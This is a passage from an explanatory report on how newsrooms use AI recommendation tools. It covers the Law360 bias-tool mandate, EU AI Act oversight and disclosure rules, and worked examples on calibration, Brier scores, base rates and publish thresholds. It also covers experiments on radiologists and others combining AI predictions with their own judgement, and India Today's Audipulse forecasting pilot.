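Finally, a named person must answer for the result, whether the editor accepted the advice or rejected it. If editors answer only for rejecting advice, anyone worried about her job is safer following the tool, even when she thinks it is wrong. The named person must also have the authority to reject the advice and the time to consider it, and time may be scarcer than authority. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, describes the middle managers she had to ask to take on AI governance as already "super packed" with daily work. Journalists also don't want to answer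 for choices they didn't make. Columbia Journalism Review reports that staff at EdSource, an education news site in California, demanded the right to remove their bylines from stories that used AI without their consent.

All four conditions are matters of degree. A recommendation that meets them leaves people a real choice, but they can still choose badly, as the flight-simulator results show. Advice that fails a condition can still be worth having. Djinn's ranking, for example, probably fails the condition that alternatives be visible.

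The Independent's archive prompts fit the term "guidance" fairly well. The journalist can decline a prompt without undoing anything and check the suggested context against the old article. She doesn't see the articles that the agent passed over, although she can presumably search for them. But Broughton also said that editors who make full use of the company's AI tools are "six times more economically productive" than those who don't, without explaining how he measured this. An editor who hears that from her chief executive may feel free to decline a prompt but much less free to stop using the tool.

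### The bias indicator at Law360

Staff at Law360, a legal news service owned by LexisNexis, were eventually required to use an AI bias tool but could reject its advice. Late in 2024 the newsroom began trying out AI tools that LexisNexis had built, including one that flagged sentences as biased and suggested more impartial wording. Its use was voluntary until 15 May 2025, when the editor-in-chief, Anne Urda, told the union that AI tools were now mandatory for all stories. Roush (2025), in *Law360 stories now must go through AI-powered “bias” tool*, notes that Andrew Deck broke the news for Nieman Lab. Practice Source's *Law360 mandates reporters use AI “bias” detection on all stories* reproduces most of Deck's report.

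A few weeks before the mandate, a LexisNexis executive had accused the newsroom of liberal bias in covering the Trump administration. She cited unspecified reader complaints and the headline "DOGE officials arrive at SEC with unclear agenda". Two employees said she had suggested the tool as a possible solution. Deck could not establish whether she was directly involved in the mandate, and Urda told staff the decision came from above her.

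In June a judge ruled against the deployment of the National Guard in Los Angeles. The tool flagged a sentence in Law360's story saying that no president in 60 years had mobilised a state's Guard without the governor's request. The sentence is a checkable statement of fact, but the tool's explanation was that the framing might "subtly critique the administration". It also suggested writing that the judge "disagreed" with the government instead of "pushed back", although his opinion called the deployment the act of a monarchist. In other stories it treated quotations from experts as evidence that the reporter was biased.

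Deck reviewed nearly a dozen such suggestions, which employees told him were typical. NYC CLC's *Take Action*, a page from a New York union federation campaigning against the mandate, says the tool frequently mistakenly flagged quotes and court filings. Neither source reports how many flags were useful, so they show that the tool made serious errors but not how often.

Law360 meets the first condition, since reporters could compare their own sentence with the suggested one. It partly meets the third, since the tool gave reasons, such as that a phrase "may suggest a perspective", and these were specific enough for a reporter to see that they were poor. But a reporter can't learn from such reasons what the tool counts as bias or how often it is wrong.

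How freely a reporter can refuse depends on what she is refusing. Reporters rejected most of the edits, so they did have the final say over individual sentences, and on this point the guidance argument is stronger than the union's campaign might suggest. But they could not skip the check. Urda told union members that managers could monitor each person's use of the tools and might discipline staff. Newsrooms also require other checks, such as legal review, and a check isn't illegitimate just because it is mandatory. But a reporter who can't skip the check has to spend time on every bad flag. She might also start writing "disagreed" in her first draft to avoid one, though Deck doesn't report that this happened. A count of rejected edits would miss that influence.

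The fourth condition was clearly not met. Employees told Deck that management hadn't made clear who in the editorial process was responsible for using the tool, or what would happen to people who refused.

On 17 June the union sent management a petition, signed by more than 90 percent of its members, asking for use to be "completely voluntary". There seems to be no public account of how management answered or whether the requirement still stands. The union's 2024 contract deal already included what NewsGuild's *Strike over! Law360 Union reaches transformative contract deal* calls "strong job protections on AI", but these evidently did not include a right to decline AI's advice.

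### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's rules on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. A company that provides such a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, remain aware that they may over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse it in any particular situation. These rules cover the power to refuse and much of the information needed to disagree, but they don't require refusal to be as easy as acceptance.

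*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In a newsroom, the context includes staffing, deadlines and rules about who must justify what, which the publisher controls rather than the software company. Awareness of the bias may not help much by itself, judging by the pilots who acted on a false fire message despite a reminder.

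Most newsroom recommendation tools fall outside Article 14 because they aren't high-risk under the Act. The high-risk category covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law and the uses listed in Annex III. The list, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, begins with biometrics. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, also names employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and notes that only specified uses within these areas count. Forecasting readership, ranking council documents and checking videos for a news desk are not listed. The annex does include systems intended to influence how people vote, but an election desk uses its model to report a result. A tool might qualify under employment if a publisher used it to evaluate its journalists instead of advising them.

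Article 14 doesn't apply yet, even to the systems it covers. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

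The transparency obligations in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). A publisher that uses AI to generate or manipulate text on a matter of public interest must tell readers that it has done so, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

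Under the European Commission's full guidelines (2026), which the law firm CMS describes as non-binding, review requires someone with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or simply having an editorial policy isn't enough. If AI makes substantive changes after an editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The publisher should also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. A sign-off rule like The Independent's would qualify only if the editor had reviewed the text to this standard before approving it.

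But this duty covers the text, not the choice of story. If a ranking leads a reporter to a council document and she writes the article herself, the newspaper has nothing to disclose under this rule. If it then posts an AI-generated summary of her article, it must label the summary unless an editor has properly reviewed it.

A related law, the European Media Freedom Act, does mention selection. It defines editorial responsibility as "effective control" over both the selection and the organisation of what a media service publishes. The European Commission says "editorial responsibility" in Article 50 should be read in line with existing media law, including this definition, but remains a separate concept. The definition doesn't settle whether an editor who accepts a ranking without looking beyond it has effective control over the selection.

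## How to read a score or a probability

An editor who sees 87 beside a council document needs to know what kind of number it is before she can agree or disagree with it. It might be a percentile rank, meaning the system placed the document above 87 percent of that day's documents. Some document will rank highest even on a day when the council did nothing of interest, so a high rank alone doesn't make a document worth opening.

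The 87 might instead be an uncalibrated score. Higher scores tend to go with better documents, but the distances between them have no fixed meaning, so an item marked 80 needn't be twice as likely to contain a story as one marked 40. The AUC of 0.93 that Spangher and colleagues reported for their front-page model depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25 but leave the AUC unchanged.

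A probability is a stronger claim than a score, and it needs a stated event and a deadline. If a story is given "an 87 percent chance of success", the newsroom can't check the forecast because nobody has agreed what counts as success or by when. It can check "an 87 percent chance that this story will have 10,000 readers within 24 hours of publication" the next day.

Some newsroom scores aren't predictions. In its newsroom playbook, the Indian broadcaster NDTV tells editors to get the highest possible "pre-publish quality score" for every story. The score comes after a checklist that includes quotes, data, spelling, plagiarism and headlines, and it seems to measure how well a story meets that checklist. NDTV calculates a separate predicted engagement score from audience data. An editor who confused the two might expect a story to be popular because its quality score was high.

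How a prediction is displayed also affects how people use it. The Finnish newspaper publisher Alma Media worked with researchers on a tool to predict, before publication, who would read a story and how many subscriptions it would bring. The tool used a neural network to compare each new text with past audience behaviour. According to Jääskeläinen, who took part in the project, it first displayed exact figures, and users concentrated on the gap between the forecast and the result. The team then replaced the figures with five categories that matched the newsroom's targets, and the tool "started to work well". Alma Media went on to use it in production. Editors found the categories easier to use, but Jääskeläinen gives no accuracy figure, so it is unclear how often the categories were right.

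### Calibration

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) defines calibration as Pr(ω = 1 | θ) = θ, where θ is the stated probability and ω equals 1 if the event happens. For example, if the probabilities are calibrated, the event happens for 70 percent of the items marked 70 percent.

To check this, a newsroom needs a record of past forecasts and their outcomes. Here is an invented one for a tool that predicts whether a story will reach 10,000 readers in a day:

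| Stated probability | Stories | Reached 10,000 readers | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 33 | 11% |
| 40% | 150 | 57 | 38% |
| 70% | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

The tool's low probabilities are close to the actual success rates, but its high ones are much too high. Of the 100 stories it gave a 70 percent chance, only 55 succeeded. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, since a calibrated tool would do this badly in only about one in a thousand such sets. With only ten stories, luck could easily explain a similar result, because five or fewer would succeed about 15 percent of the time even if the tool were calibrated. A newsroom that has used a tool for only a week therefore can't yet tell whether its numbers are probabilities.

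The ordering in the table is still correct, so the tool is worth keeping. An editor can read 90 as 70 and 70 as 55, or ask the developer to relabel the output. A language model's stated confidence of 90 percent needs the same check before anyone treats it as a probability.

A tool can be well calibrated across all stories but not for a particular kind of story. Suppose it gives 50 sports stories and 50 council stories a 70 percent chance of success each, and 45 of the sports stories and 25 of the council stories succeed. The overall success rate is 70 percent, as predicted, but the council editor should read a score of 70 percent as 50 percent. A tool can also lose its calibration when readers' habits change, or during an election week unlike anything in its data.

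Editors can make readership forecasts come true. If an editor moves a story to the top of the homepage because the tool gave it 90 percent, the story will get more readers than it would have had further down, and the forecast will look more accurate than it was. A fair test needs some stories that editors placed without seeing the forecast. Authenticity predictions don't have this problem, because a video's placement doesn't affect whether it is genuine.

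### The Brier score

The Brier score summarises a record of forecasts in one number. Each forecast's error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of the squared errors. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

For the 100 stories marked 70 percent in the table, each of the 55 successes adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each of the 45 failures adds 0.7² = 0.49. The average is 0.27, and lower is better. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the tool did on these stories. If the tool had marked them all 55 percent, it would have scored 0.2475.

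Over all 600 stories, the tool's score is 0.174. The score depends heavily on how common the event is, so it means little without a comparison. For an event that happens only 2 percent of the time, a forecaster who always says 2 percent scores 0.02, which looks excellent but doesn't help identify when the event will happen. In this record, 30 percent of stories reached 10,000 readers, and a forecaster who knew only that average and said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.21. The tool's score is about 17 percent better. Relabelling the tool's four categories with the observed frequencies would lower its score to 0.167.

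The squares are there for a reason. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating confidence or hedging makes the expected score worse. Counting correct calls doesn't penalise either, since a forecaster who says 51 percent and one who says 99 percent get the same credit. A newsroom that wants to compare its editors' forecasts with a tool's could ask the editors for probabilities and score both this way.

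### Rare stories and false alarms

Suppose a council publishes 1,000 documents, of which 20 are newsworthy, so the base rate is 2 percent. A tool has a recall of 80 percent, meaning that it flags 16 of the 20. It also flags 5 percent of the other 980 documents, which is 49 false alarms.

| | Newsworthy | Not newsworthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
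| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 65 flagged documents, 16 are newsworthy, so the tool's precision is about 25 percent. On average, a reporter has to open about four flagged documents to find one story, compared with 50 documents without the tool. She may still conclude that the tool is useless, because three out of four flagged documents are not newsworthy.

The precision is low because non-stories far outnumber stories. The tool wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 non-stories, which is 49 documents, and catches 80 percent of the 20 stories, which is 16. Many people expect a much higher precision because they overlook this imbalance. If 200 of the 1,000 documents had been newsworthy, the same tool would have flagged 160 of them and 40 of the rest, for a precision of 80 percent. If a vendor tested it on a collection in which half of the documents were newsworthy, its precision would be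 94 percent. The vendor could report this figure honestly, and a newsroom where only 2 percent of documents were newsworthy would still find that most flags were wrong.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. The tool classifies 94.7 percent of the 1,000 documents correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 98 percent correctly.

The absence of a flag is also evidence that a document is not newsworthy. Only four of the 935 unflagged documents are newsworthy, or about one in 234. A reporter who skips all the unflagged documents will miss a fifth of the stories, but she would have to read many of them to find even one of those four. She has a much better reason to open an unflagged document if someone has told her about it.

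Lowering the threshold for a flag raises recall but lowers precision. Imagine that a looser setting catches 19 of the 20 stories but raises the false alarm rate to 15 percent, or 147 documents. Of the 166 flags, 11 percent are now correct. The newsroom finds three more stories but has to read 101 more documents, or about 34 for each extra story. That figure is more useful for deciding whether to change the setting than the 11 percent precision, which averages the added flags with the earlier ones.

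### When to check, publish or wait

A lead is worth checking when its chance of being a story, multiplied by the value of the story, exceeds the cost of checking it:

*pV* > *C*.

If checking a flagged document takes 30 minutes, then at a precision of 25 percent the newsroom spends about two hours checking for each story it finds. Checking the flags is worthwhile if a story justifies more than two hours of a reporter's time. For the 101 documents that the looser setting added, the same calculation gives almost 17 hours per story, which might be worthwhile for a corruption investigation but not for a brief about parking.

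Ranks and uncalibrated scores are enough for some choices. If a reporter has time to check only ten documents, and all the documents are about equally valuable and take about as long to check, she should open the ten ranked highest, whatever their scores. She needs a probability to decide whether the tenth is worth opening at all, or whether to interview someone instead.

Publishing requires a different calculation because being wrong does harm. Let *B* be the benefit of publishing a report that proves to be true and *L* the loss from publishing one that proves to be false, both compared with publishing nothing. The expected benefit is *pB* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. Publishing now is better than not publishing at all only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

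*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

If a false report would do 19 times as much harm as a true one would do good, the threshold for publishing is 19/20, or 95 percent. If the harm and the benefit are equal, it is 50 percent. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent rule for doctors, who should treat a patient when the odds of disease exceed the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the harm of missing a sick one.

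Nobody can measure *L* and *B* precisely, so the formula is more useful for working out what ratio between them a decision implies. An editor who publishes a video that she thinks is 80 percent likely to be genuine is treating a mistake as no more than four times as bad as the scoop is good. If the video implicates a named person in a crime, she might not want to defend that ratio.

The formula also shows how much harm miscalibration can do when a tool gives high probabilities. Suppose that *L* is 19*B* and that an editor publishes every item the tool rates at 95 percent or higher, but only 85 percent of those items prove true. Each item then brings an average benefit of 0.85*B* and an average loss of 2.85*B*, for a net loss of 2*B*. The editor would do better to publish none of these items, even though most of them are true.

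Editors usually have another option, which is to wait and verify. Suppose that an hour's work will settle whether the report is true and that the delay reduces the benefit by *D*, because a rival gets there first or readers needed the information sooner. Waiting is then worth *p*(*B* − *D*), since the editor publishes only if the report is true. Publishing at once is better than waiting only if

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *D*).

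If *L* = 19*B* and delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, the threshold for publishing rises from 95 to 99.5 percent. It falls back to 95 percent only if the delay would make the story worthless. So an editor who is 97 percent sure may be right to publish if the only alternative is to drop the story, but wrong to do so if a phone call could settle the question first. These formulas assume that verification is conclusive and that delay is its only drawback. If verification is likely to leave the question open, waiting is worth less. An election desk that could wait for more votes faces the same choice.

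### Combining a prediction with other evidence

An editor often has information that the system lacks. Suppose a tool gives a council document a 20 percent chance of being newsworthy, and then a councillor rings to complain about the contract it describes. The editor must then judge how far the call should raise the estimate.

The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often such calls come in about newsworthy documents as about others. If 30 percent of newsworthy documents prompt a call from a councillor and 10 percent of the rest do, the ratio is 3. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75, and converting back to a probability gives 0.75/1.75, or about 43 percent.

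Counting documents gives the same answer. Of 100 documents marked 20 percent, 20 are newsworthy, and 6 of those prompt a call from a councillor. Of the other 80, 8 prompt a call. So 6 of the 14 documents that prompt a call are newsworthy, which is 43 percent.

An editor who ignored the tool's estimate and relied on the call alone might wrongly treat the document as a near certainty, reasoning that councillors only call when they have something to say. It would also be wrong, and an example of automation bias, to ignore the good evidence from the call and stay at 20 percent because "the system has already assessed it".

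Multiplying is correct only if the editor learns something new from the call. If the councillor's objection was already in the document the tool processed, the 20 percent may well reflect it, so the call adds little or nothing and the estimate should stay near 20 percent. If a second councillor rings after hearing about the contract from the first, multiplying by 3 again would count one complaint twice and give 69 percent. Usually the overlap is partial. After allowing for what the tool has already processed, the editor might give the call a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise the estimate to 27 percent.

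In principle, more information can't make a fully rational person's decisions worse on average. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that this guarantee doesn't hold for people who misjudge how much the AI's information overlaps with their own. A person and a program that have both drawn on the same misleading press release will agree, just as two people would.

How much the evidence overlaps depends on the tool. An editor who finds a headline catchy and a readership model that scores it are probably responding to many of the same words. A detector that analyses a video's pixels and a reporter who phones the person who filmed it use almost entirely different evidence, so their agreement should count for much more. Alex Moehring, an economist who has worked on several of these experiments, told MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that developers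 might train systems to concentrate on information the human isn't already using. Such a model could be less accurate on its own but more useful to the person working with it.

### What radiologists did with AI predictions

The best evidence on how professionals combine a probability with their own knowledge comes from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Participants gave the probability that a condition was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, an AI system's probabilities, or both. The AI used only the X-ray, and the researchers told participants this.

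As in judging newsworthiness, there was often no definitive answer to compare with. The researchers averaged the opinions of five chest specialists and counted a condition as present if the average exceeded 50 percent. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with those specialists. By that measure, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's assessment would have been more accurate than 86 percent of them, so using both could improve accuracy.

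The radiologists didn't get that gain. When they could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but on average their assessments came no closer to the specialists'. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4 percent. So they had useful information that the AI lacked, but they didn't combine it properly with the AI's predictions.

On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. AI predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when the predicted probability of a condition was close to zero, and when the radiologist was unsure. They reduced accuracy when the predicted probability was neither high nor low, and when the radiologist, working without the AI, had been confident that nothing was wrong. A person who combined the evidence correctly would not have lost accuracy in these cases.

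To explain the pattern, the researchers fitted a model of how participants revised their opinions:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, so *b* and *d* measure the weight that a person gives to each source. Someone who combines the sources correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for the overlap between them. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated its evidence as independent of theirs, although both came from the same image.

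People can underweight a source and still be misled by it. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a condition, and that an AI puts one patient's chance at 40 percent because of a shadow on the X-ray. A radiologist has already seen the shadow, thinks it harmless given the patient's history, and puts the chance at 5 percent. Compared with the 10 percent base rate, the AI's 40 percent multiplies the odds by 6. Since the radiologist has already considered the shadow, the correct multiplier might be only 1.5, which would raise her estimate to 7 percent. If she treats the prediction as fresh evidence but gives it half its weight (*b* = 0.5), she ends up at 11 percent, which is still too high.

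A prediction that looks uncertain can mislead an editor who overlooks the base rate. A probability of 40 percent is high when the base rate is 10 percent, because it is four times the usual chance. Likewise, if 2 percent of the documents in a pile are newsworthy, an editor should recognise a 20 percent chance of news as high.

A person who gives the AI too little weight, but allows correctly for the overlap between its information and her own, still benefits from its predictions, though less than she could. Double counting that overlap can make her decisions worse even when the predictions are good. The radiologists made both mistakes. As a result, Agarwal and colleagues calculate, most patients would be best served by a radiologist alone or by the AI alone, and few by a radiologist with the AI's help.

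The participants weren't hostile to the technology. Only 16 percent thought the AI was inaccurate, and about 60 percent had used AI tools in radiology before. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. But the participants had seen only 50 practice cases with the AI's output, and radiologists who worked with a system for years and learned how their cases turned out might do better.

An experiment closer to journalism supports a partly different explanation. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues paid online participants to classify statements as true or false and showed them calibrated probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. The researchers attributed this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own evidence, and found that they gave the AI's predictions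 roughly the right weight. At least 7.7 percent of participants' wrong answers came from errors in combining their own evidence with the AI's predictions.

The best arrangement in that experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's probability in those uncertain cases made almost no difference. When people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's assessment did help, and a three-level signal, such as likely false, uncertain and likely true, worked about as well as exact probabilities. This fits Alma Media's experience with its five categories and suggests that a newsroom loses little by using a few broad bands, provided somebody has checked what each band means.

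GPT-4o is now an old model. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would give people a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. That estimate is for laypeople judging statements that already had a recorded answer. A fact-checker can get evidence that those participants lacked, for example by calling a ministry.

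In another experiment, described in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received recommendations in words instead of probabilities and also gave the AI less weight than its accuracy justified. Three experiments with different people and tasks have now found that people underuse AI predictions on average. This is consistent with the flight-simulator results, because people can follow a particular piece of wrong advice too readily and still make too little use of a usually accurate tool across all their decisions.

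### India Today's Audipulse pilot

The Indian media group India Today has compared editors' forecasts directly with those of its system, Audipulse. Al Jazeera's *من يقرر ما يقرؤه الجمهور؟* ("Who decides what the public reads?") describes the pilot, drawing on a report by Neha Gupta for WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers. Before a story is published, Audipulse uses past data on clicks, reading time and engagement, the headlines and material planned for the next day, and the story's format (text, video, photo story or interactive) to predict how much engagement the story will get. It also suggests a format and a time to publish.

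In a 15-day trial, the system's predictions were 64 percent accurate, compared with 52 percent for editors' own estimates. Adding information about subjects of wide interest in India, such as elections, cricket and Bollywood, raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points. The system still performed poorly on stories with complicated backgrounds. Bal Krishna, who heads India Today's fact-checking team, says it needs more data and constant human supervision, and that the aim is to support editors, not replace them.

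Al Jazeera gives neither the number of stories nor the definition of a correct prediction, and the editors' score of 52 percent is hard to interpret without them. If forecasters only had to say whether a story would do better or worse than the median, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and the editors would have done barely better than that. But 52 percent would be impressive if they had to choose among five equally common levels of engagement, where guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

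If the categories were uneven, a forecast that always picked the most common one could do well. Jääskeläinen recalls from his years of reading audience reports that more than half of stories got almost no digital readership. In a newsroom like that, someone who predicted "low" for every story would be right more than half the time and might well beat the editors. The first check on the 64 percent is to compare it with the accuracy of this rule.

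It is also unclear whether the 64 percent includes the 11 points from elections, cricket and Bollywood. If it does, the system scored about 53 percent without them, level with the editors, and nearly all of its lead came from things any Indian editor knows. The system would still be useful, since a program can apply that knowledge consistently to every story. But if the team chose those subjects after seeing which stories had done well, and then measured the improvement on the same stories, the 11 points would overstate the gain.

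The number of stories determines how seriously to take a 12-point lead. Treating the two sets of forecasts as independent samples of *n* stories each, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.64 × 0.36 + 0.52 × 0.48)/*n*] = √(0.48/*n*).

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed 12 points:

| Stories in each sample | Standard error | 95% interval for the lead |
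|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.8 points | −7 to +31 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | +2 to +22 points |

With 50 stories, the system could be far better than the editors or somewhat worse. With 200, it is probably better, but its advantage could be anywhere from trivial to very large. The interval stops including zero at about 130 stories. A publisher as large as India Today could easily have tested more than that in 15 days, though a pilot may cover only one section of a website.

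The assumption of independence is probably wrong in two ways, which have opposite effects on the interval. If Audipulse and the editors forecast the same stories, many were easy for both, and comparing the forecasts story by story would narrow the interval. If both had been right about the same 40 percent of 200 stories, for example, it would run from 4 to 20 points. But stories published in the same fortnight aren't independent of each other, which would widen it. One big cricket match could make dozens of forecasts right or wrong together, so 200 stories could carry no more information than a much smaller number of unrelated ones.

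Audipulse also suggests when and in what form to publish. If editors saw its forecasts and acted on them during the trial, they may have helped some of those forecasts come true. A better test would keep the system's and the editors' forecasts sealed until the results were in, then score them against each other and against a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. Even if the system clearly did better, the test would show only that it forecasts engagement better than editors do, not that editors who use it make better decisions.

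Al Jazeera reports that staff were sceptical of Audipulse at first and came to trust it more after comparing its forecasts with actual results. Whether the comparison justified that trust depends on how many results they saw. With 50 stories in each sample, a system no better than the editors would come out at least 12 percentage points ahead by chance about one time in eight.

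## How predictions change judgements of newsworthiness

An editor with a perfect forecast from a system like Audipulse would still have to decide whether the story with the most readers most deserves coverage. Developers face a similar problem when they choose examples of newsworthy items to train tools that search for leads (possible stories that a newsroom hasn't yet reported). Some use a newspaper's past decisions, while others use readers' clicks or ratings from paid online workers. That choice affects which stories a reporter finds and, in time, may affect what she considers a story.

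### Learning from what newspapers printed

An article reaches the front page only if experienced editors prefer it to nearly everything else they have that day, which makes front-page placement an attractive target for prediction. Spangher and colleagues took their examples from the New York Times between 1987 and 2007, leaving out weekend editions, whose front pages tend to carry longer and more narrative pieces. Placement also depends on how much other news there was that day, which the model does not take into account. A story that led on a quiet Tuesday might have run on an inside page during an election.

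The researchers also looked at which words received the most attention inside one of their models. These included "threatens", "startling" and "stunned" for front-page articles, and "Suffolk", "Connecticut" and "Knicks" for the rest. Attention is an imperfect guide to what drives a prediction, but the researchers argue convincingly that the model learned to associate local place names with less newsworthy stories because local news usually ran in the Metro section. They then used such models to rank the minutes of the Los Angeles City Council, where nearly everything is local.

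A journalist who had been present for page-layout decisions at a national newspaper tested the rankings by reading 100 documents of each type and marking those worth assigning to a reporter. The AUC of 0.88 was for state bills, while the best model reached 0.79 for council minutes and only 0.70 for court opinions, where it would rank a newsworthy document below an unremarkable one three times in ten. The way these documents are written may be part of the difficulty. When the researchers reduced each newspaper article to the events it described, the AUC of their best model fell from 0.93 to 0.76, so much of the signal came from other parts of the text. Official documents may lack those cues, since a council clerk is unlikely to use a word like "stunned" in the minutes.

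This model also never saw the items that the newspaper rejected or didn't know about. Spangher's later study of the San Francisco Chronicle addresses that problem by asking which local policy items the newspaper covered and which it ignored. When journalists judged the results, the system identified newsworthy items with an F1 score of 68 percent. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

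A tool with 68 percent precision and 68 percent recall would get this score, and so would one with 90 percent precision and 55 percent recall. The second tool would waste little of a reporter's time but miss almost half of the stories.

A model trained on a newspaper's past coverage also learns to repeat its neglect, and retraining can make this worse. Suppose that over ten years a newspaper covered 40 of 400 council items about the city centre, and 2 of 200 about an outlying district where it had no reporter, although one item in ten deserved a story in both places. A model that relied on location would give items from the centre a 10 percent chance of coverage and items from the outlying district a 1 percent chance. Both figures are calibrated, since they match how often the newspaper covered such items. But a newsroom that opens only items above 5 percent will see nothing from the outlying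 district, and when the developers retrain the model on the new coverage, the 1 percent will fall towards zero.

Testing the model on coverage it hasn't seen won't reveal any neglect it has learned from the newspaper, because the test data contain the same neglect. Asking journalists to judge the items afresh might reveal it, as long as they don't share the newspaper's habits.

Past coverage may also have a slant that editors wouldn't defend. In *Supplemental Appendix for What is Newsworthy?*, Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues cite a large literature on the hypothesis that news coverage favours negative events and sensational topics. If that is right, a model trained on past coverage learns this slant along with the editors' skill.

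### Ratings from people outside the newsroom

Developers can avoid copying a newspaper's habits by asking people outside it what is interesting. Nishal and Diakopoulos (2022), in *From Crowd Ratings to Predictive Models of Newsworthiness to Support Science Journalism*, paid online workers to rate computer science papers posted online before peer review. The workers read each abstract and rated qualities such as relevance to current events, surprise, controversy and the number of people affected. The researchers combined these ratings into one score and trained a model to predict it for unrated papers.

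Two science journalists independently judged 55 papers as a check. They considered eight of the model's ten highest-ranked papers newsworthy, but only two of the next five. With numbers this small, a different opinion about one paper would change the top-ten figure by ten percentage points. The workers' ratings agreed only moderately with the journalists', with a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

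The journalists' written reasons help explain the disagreement. One journalist dismissed a paper on teaching anatomy in virtual reality because using the technology that way wasn't unusual, which a layperson may not know. A technical survey of recommender systems seemed dull as a paper, but one journalist thought it could lead to a story about algorithms that exploit personal data. The journalists also considered which publication might want a story and whether they could explain it. Nishal and Diakopoulos didn't ask the online workers about most of these matters, reasoning that people outside the profession couldn't judge them.

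This kind of target can leave out newsworthy papers before anyone rates them. The researchers kept only papers in eleven categories that they thought more likely to contain news, which reduced about 20,000 computer science papers to 4,157, and then sampled 500 of those for training. This was a sensible way to limit the work in a first study, but a model can't learn to recognize newsworthy theoretical results if its developers removed theoretical papers at the start.

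### The German homepage experiment

Readers click constantly, so a system that predicts clicks has far more data than one that predicts editors' choices. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) compares a click-predicting system with human editors at a large German news site, which had more than 20 million visitors a month and earned its money from advertising. The experiment ran from December 2017 until the following spring.

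Aeppel's *New Research Examines Algorithms vs Editors* describes an early version of the study, in which researchers randomly divided readers into two groups to compare how often they clicked. One group saw the homepage as the editors had assembled it, while for the other an algorithm filled one of four slots with a story chosen to suit each reader's past behaviour.

On average, the algorithm's choices drew more clicks than the editors'. It did worse with readers it had little data on. The two performed about equally once a reader had made about ten visits, and the algorithm did better after that, though each additional visit beyond about fifty brought smaller gains. Editors did better when an important story broke, because there was little past data to predict how readers would respond. Kizielewicz (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?*, adds that experienced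 editors did better than less experienced ones.

The best combination of editors and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13 percent. In practice, the algorithm would choose for regular readers on ordinary days, and editors would choose in all other cases. If 2 percent of visitors normally click on a slot, the rate would rise to 2.26 percent. That is useful for a site with 120 million page views a month, though Ananya Sen, one of the researchers, pointed out that it is far below the 40 or 50 percent increase that some people had expected. Because 13 percent is the maximum, an ordinary newsroom should probably expect less.

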